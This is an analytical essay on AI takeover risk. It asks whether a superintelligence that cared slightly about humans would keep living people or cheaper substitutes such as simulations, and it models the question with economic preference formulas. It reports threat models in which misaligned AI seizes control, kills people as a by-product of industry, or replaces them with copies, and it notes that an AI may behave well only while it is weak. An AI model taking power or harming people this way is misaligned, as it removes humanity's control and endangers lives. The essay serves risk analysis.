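# Would an AI that cared slightly about humans keep real people or a cheaper substitute?

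## The hope that a little care would be enough

The cheapest-satisfier argument concerns what would happen to humanity if a very powerful AI took control of the world while caring about humans only slightly. Some people find that prospect less frightening than it sounds, because humans need very little compared with what an AI could get by mining asteroids and harvesting the Sun. Even a faint wish for humans to exist might therefore lead it to let them live. Proponents of the argument answer that the AI could satisfy that wish without helping the people now alive. It might run a simulation of some humans, or keep a few simplified ones, and use its remaining resources for its other goals.

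### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any person or organisation at essentially all intellectual work, from physics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. None exists yet, and Cal Newport says in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody, including Anthropic and OpenAI, knows how to create one. The people in the dispute below disagree, or at least think the possibility is serious enough to reason about.

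An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It needs neither malice nor consciousness to do this, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the belief that only a conscious AI could be a threat as a common misconception. Researchers worry because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, more resources and a better chance of survival. An AI that wanted only to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and more still if nobody could switch it off.

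In a takeover, misaligned AIs end up with effectively all the power. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) excludes cases where the AIs bought that power from humans in deals they then largely honoured. The definition doesn't require that anyone die. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung report in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that researchers tend to regard a takeover as an ethical catastrophe, a view the two find especially plausible if humanity would lose control over its own future. Both sides of the dispute agree that a takeover would be terrible, but they disagree about whether there would be people around afterwards.

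### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

The usual case for expecting death assumes an AI that is indifferent to humans. *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, gives three reasons such an AI would kill people. First, living things contain energy and atoms that the AI could use. Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Second, an AI that built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures its light, would freeze the Earth even if it never attacked anyone. Third, a species that has just produced one superintelligence could produce another, a rival that the first would have reason to prevent.

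Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied in the comments that the Dyson sphere was a distraction. He thought it far more likely that very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate before one was built. Greenblatt also expects deaths mainly as a by-product of industry, which might even boil the oceans.

Non-specialists meet the same reasoning in a shorter form. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers argue about AI risk, found 14 instances of it from 12 speakers. One step in their argument is that most possible sets of goals have no place for humans. The hope that slight care would be enough challenges that step, because an AI's goals will come from a training process full of human material rather than a random draw from all possible goals.

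### Slight care and great wealth

Developers train today's leading AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, then train them further to be helpful and considerate. Even if that second stage fails and the resulting system would take over given the chance, a little concern for people might survive among its other goals.

An AI with vast resources might need to care only slightly about humans to keep them alive. Christiano pointed out that one trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for all of humanity together. People spend more than that on almost anything anyone has ever cared about. His examples include treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that the spenders are fairly sure do not exist. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a very weak preference for keeping them alive could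 decide whether they live.

An AI could also spare humanity out of self-interest. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes an AI that ignores human interests altogether and looks for conditions under which humanity still escapes catastrophe, for instance because the AI must compete with rivals for what humans produce. The hope about slight care doesn't depend on such conditions, but it does require the AI to want something about humans for its own sake.

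Christiano gave his fullest version of the argument in another comment thread in 2023. By kindness he meant giving some weight to what existing weaker agents themselves want. A farmer who liked the look of cows might be happier with artificial cow-shaped objects, whereas a kind person cares a little about the actual cows getting what they want. He judged that humans collectively would give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. Yet Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, seemed to him about 90% confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth. He found it strange to be that sure that the next kind of mind would be a million times less kind than humans, the only clever minds anyone has been able to observe.

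Christiano also argued that such slight kindness takes almost none of a mind's resources, so there is little pressure from evolution or training to remove it. A mind with a jumble of many preferences also has many chances for one of them to be kind. He summarised Yudkowsky as saying that human kindness came from a long string of accidents, such as people needing to trade favours, using empathy to model one another and having religion. Christiano thought this made kindness in other minds more likely, because if ten separate accidents each pushed humans towards kindness, a different sort of mind would probably have accidents of its own. His examples for AI were that systems learn to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and that they operate among people who expect them to behave kindly.

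He did find one counterargument impressive. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever and then more or less stopped, whereas developers keep training an AI as it grows more intelligent, and that continued training might remove its kindness. He answered that this would happen only if kindness were a handicap in training.

The figure of a millionth is Christiano's judgement, and he cites no accounts for it, but it is not demanding. On his own scale it comes to about $100 million a year, less than a single large conservation charity spends, though money for species and landscapes may not count as respecting what animals want. The step from humans to AI is weaker, since one observed species is little evidence of how common a trait is among minds in general. It is still some evidence against near-certainty that AIs will lack the trait, which is the view Christiano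 was disputing. He wrote that he could imagine arguing the chance that an AI would care a bit down to 50%, but not to 10%. He also put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%, largely because AIs might kill people while fighting humans or one another, regardless of how they felt about humans afterwards.

### The dispute from 2023 to 2026

In reply, Soares agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that people now alive would enjoy their future. But he objected to the words "in precisely the right way", arguing that an AI could care about the preferences of weak agents in a great many ways, few of which end well for humans. He renamed Christiano's notion "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" carried too many other associations. He had not really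 tried to quantify his confidence and was unsure whether he would go above 90%.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) is the most widely quoted contribution and the easiest to misread. Yudkowsky was refuting people who thought that the size of the solar system would protect humans from an AI that did not care about them. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. He compared asking a superintelligence to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given many millions to charity, but Yudkowsky had already said that this was beside the point and allowed that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted to. The essay therefore barely addresses Christiano's claim, which is about whether the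 AI would want to spare Earth, and several commenters asked Yudkowsky to respond to it.

He and Soares did so the following year, alongside their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), a page of the book's online supplement, grants for the sake of argument that an AI might devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They still call the hope an illusion, because they expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one. The AI would then alter the humans it kept, much as a human conservationist might remove agonising parasites from nature. They also give several readings of the quoted phrase that would satisfy the AI and appal the people concerned, but insist that these are illustrations, not predictions.

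Greenblatt's notes, from the same year, are the most explicit attempt to put probabilities on this hope. He thought it perhaps 85% likely that a victorious AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. He gave around a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or because several AIs were racing one another. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead, he expected about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of outright extinction. These numbers are rough, and he called the notes low-effort. Besides care, the 85% includes the possibility that someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would compensate the AI for keeping humans alive. A commenter who took that possibility more seriously than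 any other gave only about a 1% chance that the AI would have picked up the right preference in training.

The disagreement continued in 2026 with *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, in which Levin says he thinks Greenblatt puts too much weight on middling outcomes. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and that an AI that had to fight them would probably go on to kill the rest. For billions to die as collateral damage while the rest lived on, the AI's preference for humans would have to fall in a narrow range, strong enough to make it avoid killing people on its way to power but too weak to make it mind killing them afterwards. Levin gives a 63% chance that fewer than one person in a hundred dies, 8% to something in between, and 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. These figures are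 consistent only if nearly all takeovers fall in the two deadlier groups, which leaves very little room for the outcome hoped for here, a takeover that almost everyone survives. His reasons for discounting that outcome concern conflict and AI irrationality much more than how much an AI would care.

### Real people or a substitute

Throughout the exchange, usually in asides, people also doubt that an AI that cared slightly about humans would keep real people rather than a substitute. In 2023 Soares told Christiano that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but that he did not count it as survival if the AI then built an optimised facsimile of them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote a speech in which a far-future AI declines to preserve the Earth because simulations would serve its research just as well and take absurdly few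 resources to run. It would set the people in them back to 1999. The commenter who gave Greenblatt's training story a 1% chance imagined that if some human-related goal did survive training, the usual result would be crude simulated humans praising the AI around the clock.

Greenblatt noted that preserving the Earth takes more resources than keeping human bodies alive in a shelter, which takes more than keeping people only as emulations, computer models of particular brains detailed enough to behave as those brains would. (He counts an emulation as a death unless the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection.) An AI trying to save resources could go beyond the options he lists by emulating fewer people, running them in less detail, or inventing new people who need less to be satisfied.

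Suppose the hopeful side is right, and the AI has a weak preference concerning humans, for which it would give up only a tiny share of its resources. A satisfier is anything that meets this preference by the AI's own standard. Because the AI has other uses for everything it owns, it has a reason to choose the satisfier that takes the fewest resources. Would that be the people now living on Earth, or a substitute for them?

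Those who still expect real people to survive have two main replies. The first is that keeping real humans would take so few of such an AI's resources that switching to a substitute would save it almost nothing. The second is that the AI may care about these people in particular, in which case a substitute would not satisfy the preference, however few resources it took.

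## The cheapest-satisfier argument, step by step

The argument has four premises.

1. More than one kind of thing satisfies the AI's preference about humans. Simulated people, for example, might satisfy it as well as living people do, or nearly as well.
2. These things differ in cost, and some substitute costs less than the people now alive.
3. The AI has other uses for whatever it saves.
4. The AI notices the cheaper option and chooses it for that reason.

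If all four premises are true, the AI keeps the cheapest satisfier, and the people now alive gain nothing from its concern. The AI doesn't have to dislike anyone for this to happen. The premises also don't require its preference to be weak, so an AI that cared a great deal would make the same choice if it saw no difference between a living person and a simulated one.

People who expect the AI to care about these humans in particular deny the first premise. People who reply that keeping real humans would take very few resources have more trouble finding a premise to deny. They can agree that a simulation would take fewer, and an AI that rated the two exactly equal would choose the simulation even to save a trillionth of its resources, just as a shopper choosing between identical tins takes the one that costs a penny less. Their reply works only if the AI thinks the substitute is at least slightly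 worse, in which case a small enough saving won't make up for the difference.

Some people also doubt the remaining premises. An AI that had fully satisfied its other aims would have no use for the resources it saved, and a lazy one might never look for ways to save them. Yudkowsky expects neither kind of AI. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he supposes that training leaves an AI with a hundred assorted wants, and argues that it could probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better by using a little more energy. He also doubts that a lazy AI would stay lazy, since building a hard-working successor might be the way to get things done with the least effort. He only sketches the technical case for each claim.

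A reader of *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), disagreed. The reader cited Herbert Simon's observation that people stop looking once they find an answer that is good enough, and thought a sensibly designed mind would do the same. Such an AI would not specifically seek the cheapest satisfier. Real people already exist, so keeping them might be the first good-enough option it finds, provided its industry didn't kill them in the meantime.

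### A model of the choice

Count all the AI's resources as 1, and let x stand for some arrangement concerning humans, such as keeping everyone alive on Earth or running a simulation. The AI picks the x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

w·v(x) − c(x)

The weight of the preference, w, is the largest share of its resources that the AI would give up to satisfy the preference completely. The function v(x) measures how well x satisfies the preference, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and c(x) is the share of resources that x uses up. In the model, c(x) also represents the value of what those resources would otherwise have achieved for the AI's other aims.

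Suppose that real people satisfy the preference completely and cost r. A substitute costs s, which is less than r, and the AI puts a discount of d on it, so that v is 1 − d. A discount of 0 means the AI thinks the substitute just as good as real people, and a discount of 1 means it thinks the substitute worthless. The AI then compares three options:

- keep nobody, which is worth 0;
- keep real people, which is worth w − r;
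- keep the substitute, which is worth w(1 − d) − s.

The AI prefers keeping real people to keeping no one when w > r. It prefers them to the substitute when w − r > w(1 − d) − s, which simplifies to w·d > r − s. Real people survive only if both conditions hold. The AI's care for them must outweigh the resources they use, and the part of that care that only real people can satisfy must outweigh the extra resources they use compared with the substitute.

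A passage about trade in Yudkowsky's essay contains an everyday version of the second condition. Bernard Arnault will pay you $77 for an Oreo only if it is worth more than $77 to him and he can't buy one for less elsewhere. Christiano, by contrast, compared only how strongly the AI cares about people with what the AI would give up by sparing them. That was enough for his argument because kindness in his sense goes to weaker agents who already exist. A substitute is then worthless, so d is 1 and the second condition follows from the first.

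To see how the conditions work together, suppose that keeping everyone who is alive today would take a billionth of the AI's resources and a simulated population would take a trillionth. Keeping real people would then take an extra 0.999 billionths, and the discount would have to exceed that figure divided by w.

| Weight of the preference (w) | Discount above which the AI keeps real people | What it keeps if the discount is 0.1 |
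|---|---|---|
| Half a billionth | None is high enough | The substitute |
| Two billionths | About 0.5 | The substitute |
| Twenty billionths | About 0.05 | Real people |
| A millionth | About 0.001 | Real people |

In the top row, the AI cares too little about humans to spend the resources needed to keep real people, but it will still run the simulation unless it thinks the simulation is almost worthless. In the bottom row, the weight it gives to humans is a thousand times the resources real people need, so even a tiny discount on the simulation is enough for it to keep them. If the discount is exactly 0, the AI chooses the simulation in every row, and it would do so even if w were a half.

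Once a simulation needs far fewer resources than real people, shrinking it further saves the AI little more. Suppose real people would take a billionth of the AI's resources. Replacing them with a simulation that takes a trillionth would save 0.999 billionths, and one that takes a thousandth of a trillionth would save 0.999999 billionths. The saving can never exceed the resources real people would take. Proof that a simulated human could be extremely small would therefore add little to the argument, but a good estimate of what real people would need, or of how the AI would rate a copy, could settle it.

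A discount of exactly 0 may also be hard for an AI to reach. Bostrom argued that an AI with a modest target for paperclips would never be completely certain that it had hit the target, and so would keep making more. John Danaher, who relays the argument in a summary of Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says he doesn't know what to make of such remote possibilities. Bostrom meant the argument as a warning, but here the same doubt could help people. An AI that saw one chance in a thousand that simulated humans counted for nothing would in effect put a discount of 0.001 on them, which at a weight of a millionth is just enough for it to keep real people. This works only if the AI treats the matter as an open question, which it wouldn't if its own standard plainly counted simulated humans.

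### Spending less and getting more

An AI could favor the "cheapest" satisfier for two different reasons. It might want one human population to exist, use as few resources as possible on it, and spend the rest on something else. Or it might set aside a fixed share of its resources for humans and try to get the most out of that share. Under the invented figures, the first AI keeps one simulated population with a trillionth of its resources, while the second runs a thousand of them with a billionth.

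The reply that keeping real humans takes few resources works well if the AI wants to use less, because switching to a substitute would free only a sliver of resources for its other projects. The reply is weak if the AI wants more of what it values. Keeping real people would then mean giving up a thousand simulated populations that the AI wants for the same reason it wants the people, however large the rest of the universe is. This second problem arises only if the AI's preference is not satiable, so that one population isn't enough. Christiano allowed for something like it in the comment thread *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, where he listed ways that humans might die even if an AI cared a bit. Among them were that sparing humans might take a surprising amount of resources, and that the AI might have scope-sensitive preferences, meaning it keeps wanting more,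 so that not killing humans would be a real sacrifice.

Soares and Yudkowsky illustrate both pressures in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of their book's online supplement. They first discuss the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, who believed that an AI that valued simplicity would love humans because humans are so good at simplifying. They find the same mistake in a plan by Elon Musk's company xAI to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, on the theory that humans supply both. They then work through the case of an AI that cares about symmetry, because "truth" and "beauty" sound so agreeable that people stop thinking.

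An AI that valued symmetry could get more of it by rearranging the atoms in a human body, or in a whole civilisation, than by keeping humans, even though humans are roughly symmetrical and make many symmetrical things, such as car wheels. Soares and Yudkowsky compare keeping humans for this purpose to the film *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in pods as a source of heat and electricity although there are better ways to generate both. They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that the AI has a peculiar notion of symmetry on which humans score very highly. Even then, the humans now alive wouldn't be the best available. The AI could repeatedly clone the most symmetrical person or engineer improved ones, and it would have no reason to let any of them move around freely. Storing them in something like a farm would take fewer resources and leave room for more.

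Soares and Yudkowsky draw a comparison with chickens. People keep hens because they have no more efficient way to make eggs. But factory farm executives care mainly about the number of eggs, so they keep the birds in very unpleasant conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Over the centuries farmers have also bred hens that lay faster, and meat chickens with breasts so huge that some of the birds can't walk. People may eventually stop keeping some farm animals. Beef takes a great deal of farmland, and start-ups are now trying to make it without the cow. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that people who were better at rearranging atoms would keep far fewer cows. Soares had made a similar point in *But why would the AI kill us?*, noting that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived.

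The chicken example is the most persuasive part of the argument because it is real. Farmers wanted more meat, and the way they got it produced birds that couldn't walk, though nobody set out to do that. The case shows that wanting a product protects the animal only as far as the product requires. We can learn little from it about what happens when somebody cares about the animal, and Soares and Yudkowsky don't claim otherwise. They point out that the pressure on farms to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens directly. They also set aside an AI that specifically cared about human welfare and wanted people to be happy for that reason, saying "then that's one thing". They argue against the belief that some simpler preference would do instead.

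### Smiles

Bostrom's version of the problem is closer to the case of people. He uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI that achieves its goal in a way its programmers didn't foresee and wouldn't have wanted. The idea is older than AI. *Superintelligence 12* mentions genies and King Midas, and notes that the idea had been applied to machines by 1947, in the story *With Folded Hands*. A commenter there pointed out that genies in stories often twist a wish on purpose to teach the wisher a lesson, whereas the AI in Bostrom's examples pursues the goal it has and ignores anything left out of it.

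Danaher's main example is an AI with the goal of making people smile. Its programmers imagine it telling jokes, but he calls jokes a laborious way to produce smiles, and paralysing everyone's face in a grin is much more efficient. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it can put electrodes in their pleasure centres. The AI may understand perfectly well that the programmers meant none of this, but it has no goal of doing what they meant.

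Yudkowsky had earlier used smiles as an example when criticising a proposal by Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that any superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, so he thought this outcome absurd. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that the hard part is deciding which of two things counts, since telling them apart is easy.

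He added that the plan would fail even if the AI learned exactly the right concept of a human smile. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the plan would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". If this is right, an AI's good behaviour towards people today is weak evidence of whether it would accept a substitute, because it can't yet make one. Hibbard later proposed that expressions of human agreement should help to define happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would then mass-produce things that, by its own standards, resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which he chose because hydrogen is easy to make.

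In both men's examples, smiles are the AI's main aim and it can use the whole galaxy, so it has almost no reason to save resources for anything else. The examples differ in what happens to the people. Petersen (2016) puts the two side by side in a footnote to *Superintelligence as superethical*. The wording of the goal matters a good deal, because an AI that wants to maximise smiles can do without humans, while one that wants to make *us* smile needs us to exist. In Bostrom's version the people are still there, paralysed. Caring about particular people may therefore keep them in existence without making their lives any good.

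Petersen also shows how much depends on what the AI counts as a satisfier. He asks whether an AI that wants paperclips would count ones that are 20 nanometres long, snap at a touch, or exist only in a computer simulation. He also asks whether paperclips count if nobody could ever use them because the AI is turning all the paper and people into more paperclips. He notes that the AI is considerably less threatening if a paperclip must have some chance of being useful. Similarly, a preference for people who live in a real society, with children and a future, rules out many substitutes that a preference for human faces allows. Petersen is hopeful because an AI would have to settle such details by reasoning about what it really wants, which he thinks could lead it to ethics. That is possible, but an AI that wants paperclips might reason just as carefully and decide that 20-nanometre ones count.

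### The further step to direct care

Symmetry has nothing to do with people, and smiling is only one thing that people do, so reasoning that works for eggs may not apply to an AI that cares about people's welfare. The symmetry-loving AI doesn't discount a clone for being a copy, and prefers the clone if it is more symmetrical than the original. For the argument to apply to an AI that cares about people directly, someone has to show that its discount on a substitute would also be very small. With the invented figures and a weight of a millionth, the argument requires the AI to consider a simulated population more than 99.9% as good as the real one.

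On the *If Anyone Builds It* page about AIs that care a little, Soares and Yudkowsky discuss direct care. They warn that a partly successful training process might give an AI something that merely resembles humanity's values, rather than all of those values at a low weight. In the model, an AI with all of humanity's values at a low weight has a small w and the right v. An AI whose values merely resemble ours has the wrong v, and raising w only makes it put more resources into the wrong thing. One outcome they imagine is a cheapest-satisfier case, in which an AI wants free people to get what they want but decides that it can't spare much physical matter for them. It digitises everyone's brain and leaves the results alone in a simulated world, where the first to master the environment become permanent dictators. This case is milder than the clones, since the AI starts from the brains of people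 who exist.

Someone can care about welfare and still accept substitutes. A person who objects to factory farming only because hens suffer would be satisfied with an empty barn, while a different flock would satisfy someone who wants there to be contented hens. Neither has any reason to save the hens now in the cages, except that those hens are already there.

Horses have done better than that, and Soares says the ones still around after they stopped being useful are there because some humans enjoy having them around. He accepts that humans would be "in the clear" with an AI that felt the same about them, provided it enjoyed having humans around more than the "plethora of puppets" it could build out of their atoms. This is close to the model's second condition, except that the AI might like the puppets more than people, and would then make the swap even if it saved nothing.

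A commenter on his post suggested that an AI trained on human culture might well come to respect the boundaries of other beings, a motive that puppets couldn't satisfy. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone, though it would have no reason to create humans if there were none. It would gain nothing by replacing people, so the first premise would be false of it. The commenter argued from what seemed likely to form in a messy mind and gave no evidence from actual systems. The commenter also allowed that people might lose the Earth and get only "some virtual world in a tiny corner of existence".

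## How much a weak preference would spend

The two-condition model assumes that an AI would give up some of its resources for the sake of humans. But an AI could care slightly about people and give up nothing, just as someone can wish the local opera house well without ever buying a ticket. How much it gives up depends on the form of both its preference about humans and its other preferences.

Let R be everything the AI owns and h the amount it spends on humans, which leaves R − h for its other aims.

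### Spending rules

Start with an AI that never tires of anything. Each unit it spends on humans is worth a to it, and each unit it spends on its other aims is worth 1, no matter how much it has already spent. It tries to make this total as large as possible:

a·h + (R − h)

Here *a* is the value the AI gets from a unit of resources spent on humans, if a unit spent on its other goals is worth 1. If *a* is 0.01, moving a unit to humans gains 0.01 and loses 1, so the AI moves nothing. It would move everything if *a* were 1.01. Economists call such preferences linear. An AI with two linear preferences spends everything on the stronger one.

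A substitute that uses fewer resources can reverse this result without helping anyone now alive. Suppose a living person uses one unit of resources and is worth 0.01 to the AI. A simulation that the AI values equally, but that uses only a thousandth of a unit, is worth 10 per unit. The AI then puts all its resources into simulated people, and takes the planet from living people to make room for the computers.

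With diminishing returns, each extra unit adds less than the one before. The usual formula for this uses a logarithm. If the AI's concern for humans has diminishing returns and its other aims are still linear, the total is

a·ln(h) + (R − h)

and the AI stops spending on humans when the next unit would do equally well elsewhere, which happens at h = a. With a = 5 it spends five units if it owns a hundred, and still only five if it owns a billion. Now let its other aims have diminishing returns as well:

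a·ln(h) + (1 − a)·ln(R − h)

The best choice becomes h = a·R. If a is a billionth, the AI spends a billionth of its wealth on humans, however rich it gets. So an AI's spending on humans grows in proportion to its wealth only if extra wealth becomes less and less useful for everything else.

A bounded preference has a ceiling, B, that no quantity can exceed. One formula for it is

B·(1 − e^(−h/k)) + (R − h)

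where k sets how quickly the AI approaches the ceiling. As long as B is larger than k, the AI spends k·ln(B/k). With k = 1 and B = 20, it spends about three units and gets 95% of the way to the ceiling. Making B a hundred times larger raises its spending to only 7.6 units.

An AI with a bounded preference for people may use resources to improve their quality even when it wouldn't use them to increase their number. Suppose the AI values n people of quality q at B·q·(1 − e^(−n/N)), where N is the population at which extra people start to matter noticeably less. It already runs a simulated population of 10N and rates its quality at 0.9. Doubling that population would add less than 0.00005·B. Replacing the simulations with real people, whom it rates at 1, would add about 0.1·B, more than two thousand times as much. The AI makes the replacement if 0.1·B is more than the value it places on the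 extra resources required. An AI that valued people linearly would instead choose a thousand simulations at 0.9 over one living person at 1.

A threshold preference is the simplest kind of satiable preference. The AI gains w if its provision for humans meets a minimum standard, and gains nothing for falling short or more for exceeding it. If T is the least it can spend to meet the standard, the AI spends exactly T when w is greater than T, and otherwise nothing. Suppose an AI would spend up to twenty billionths of its resources. If a simulation that takes a trillionth meets the standard, the AI spends a trillionth, although it would have spent twenty thousand times as much. If only living people meet the standard, and keeping them takes a billionth, it spends a billionth. The cheapest-satisfier argument fits this kind of preference best.

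The argument fits less well if the AI's other aims can also be fully satisfied. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research project, SatisfIA, on agents whose goals are all constraints to fulfil, with no quantity to maximise. Once it had fulfilled them all, such an agent would have no reason to save resources, or to prefer living people to a simulation that also met its constraints, so it might keep either.

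Lexically ordered preferences work like a dictionary, which looks at the second letter of two words only when the first letters match. If P is the number of paperclips in a world and H is how well humans do there, an AI that puts paperclips first prefers world A to world B when

P(A) > P(B), or P(A) = P(B) and H(A) > H(B)

An AI that put paperclips first and used its preference for humans only to break ties would choose a trillion and one paperclips with no people over a trillion paperclips and eight billion people. A commenter under Greenblatt's takeover notes for Redwood Research expected something similar from real systems. The commenter thought most AIs that come from Earth would choose a world with humans over an otherwise identical world without them, because humans are so central to the training data, but few would give up a solar system's worth of computers for it. An AI that put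 humans first would give up any number of paperclips to avoid a substitute it valued even slightly less than real people.

### What "non-substitutable" means

People sometimes answer the cheapest-satisfier argument by calling humans irreplaceable. Economists have a measure for this, the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. If one good becomes 1% dearer relative to another, the ratio in which a buyer uses the two shifts by σ per cent. Two brands of the same petrol have an enormous elasticity, while left and right shoes have an elasticity close to 0. The standard formula for an AI whose elasticity between humans and its other aims never changes is

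[a·h^ρ + (1 − a)·(R − h)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The AI therefore divides its resources so that h/(R − h) = (a/(1 − a))^σ. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the pair of logarithms above.) The table sets a, the weight on humans, at one millionth throughout.

| Elasticity (σ) | Share the AI spends on humans |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−60 |
| 2 | A trillionth |
| 1 | A millionth |
| 0.5 | A thousandth |
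| Close to 0 | About half |

"It cares about us a millionth as much" can therefore describe an AI that spends essentially nothing on humans or one that spends half its resources on them.

Even the AI in the bottom row, which can't do without humans of some kind, might not keep the people now alive, because simulated humans may be enough for it. Living people are safe only if the elasticity of substitution between them and their replacements is also low.

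Environmental economists have argued over the same distinction. Under weak sustainability, a country may run down its forests and fisheries as long as it builds enough machines, roads and schools to keep its total wealth from falling. Under strong sustainability, it must preserve some natural assets themselves because nothing manufactured can replace what they do. For example, more fishing boats can't make up for a sea with no fish.

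An AI with the weak-sustainability attitude might value L living people and S simulated ones at L + 0.9·S. It would accept about 8.9 billion simulations in exchange for 8 billion people. An AI that accepted no substitution might instead value them at the smaller of L and S, so a trillion simulations with nobody alive would be worth nothing to it. That AI could want simulations very much and still refuse them as replacements. People's safety therefore depends on how readily an AI would accept a substitute for them, and its general opinion of simulations is a poor guide to that.

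Another commenter under the Redwood Research notes doubted that desires are usually so strict, since a plush toy can satisfy the wish for a pet. That is true for some children, but few people who already have a dog would swap it for a toy, and the AI would likewise start out in a world that already had people.

### Peaches and apples

The same comment thread contains the most direct dispute about how much an AI would give up for humans it cared about only slightly. A commenter accused Greenblatt of a fallacy in moving from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated". Suppose preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy the AI could have colonised. That may be only a billionth of the galaxies within its reach, but it contains something like a hundred billion suns that the AI could use for something it likes better.

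The commenter imagined a shopper who valued peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. That shopper would just eat peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time or giving them 1% of the pantry. Even a shopper who liked some variety might rotate among five favourite fruits and never get to apples, ranked tenth. Greenblatt had treated small motivations as enough unless something interfered. The commenter thought this was backwards, because small motivations have no effect by default, and an AI would need some extra feature, such as diminishing returns on all its other desires, for them to influence what it does.

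A toy example in the same comment shows how a language model's answers could differ from its actions. If the model can replace a galaxy with a preserved Earth in a single move, a slight preference for the Earth gives it some chance of making that move. If the replacement takes a long plan, the model has many chances to switch to something it prefers more strongly. If it has a 1% chance of sticking with the Earth at each of five independent steps, its chance of completing the plan is one in ten billion. Measuring slight preferences with quick questions may therefore overstate how likely a model is to act on them over a long plan.

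Greenblatt replied that he was assuming neither diminishing returns nor a taste for variety. He used "slight caring" to mean caring enough to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, and he would call the case of the apples a slight *preference*. He later distinguished two cases. You might give a billionth of your resources to something even after learning that you were extremely rich and that the money could buy a great deal. Or you might give up a fixed amount of other goods for it, so that the share you spent fell as you got richer. He was predicting that an AI's kindness could be of the first kind, growing in proportion to its wealth.

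In the formulas above, this is the difference between h = a·R, or relative caring, and h = a, or absolute caring. 

A comment under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* gives a human example of a weak preference stated as an absolute amount. Its writer didn't believe that humans are even slightly kind in Christiano's sense, but might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish. We can't infer from this what the same person would pay with a billion dollars in the bank.

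One commenter in the thread called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to have human-like scope insensitivity built into its preferences. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to respond to large quantities much as one would to small ones, and familiar examples come from surveys of what people would pay to protect wildlife. The commenter thought that humans arguably have it, but that a general version would badly damage a superintelligence's capabilities. Greenblatt answered that an AI's preferences might be very inhuman and still not be linear, or not be solely about how matter ends up arranged.

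The reply confuses being unable to tell large quantities apart with valuing each additional unit less. An AI that couldn't tell a thousand factories from a million would plan badly, and training would probably correct that. But an investor who can count still gets less from the second million dollars than from the first. Diminishing returns in what an AI ultimately wants don't require any mistake in its arithmetic, so it is hard to see why greater capability would remove them.

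Greenblatt can define slight caring as he likes, but that doesn't make an AI likely to care in that way. An AI that ranks whole worlds by adding up the value of their contents devotes a constant share of its resources to humans only if something like the double-logarithm formula describes its preferences. Otherwise it needs another kind of motive, such as a reluctance to kill those who already exist when sparing them takes few resources. Greenblatt's best example relies on this kind of motive. He thought that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour humans, who just happened to be using the matter first.

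The peaches objection holds only if the AI's main aims stay close to linear across billions of galaxies and the AI has no such reluctance. These conditions fit an AI that wants paperclips better than one with a jumble of wants picked up from human writing, but nobody knows which of these a superintelligence would resemble.

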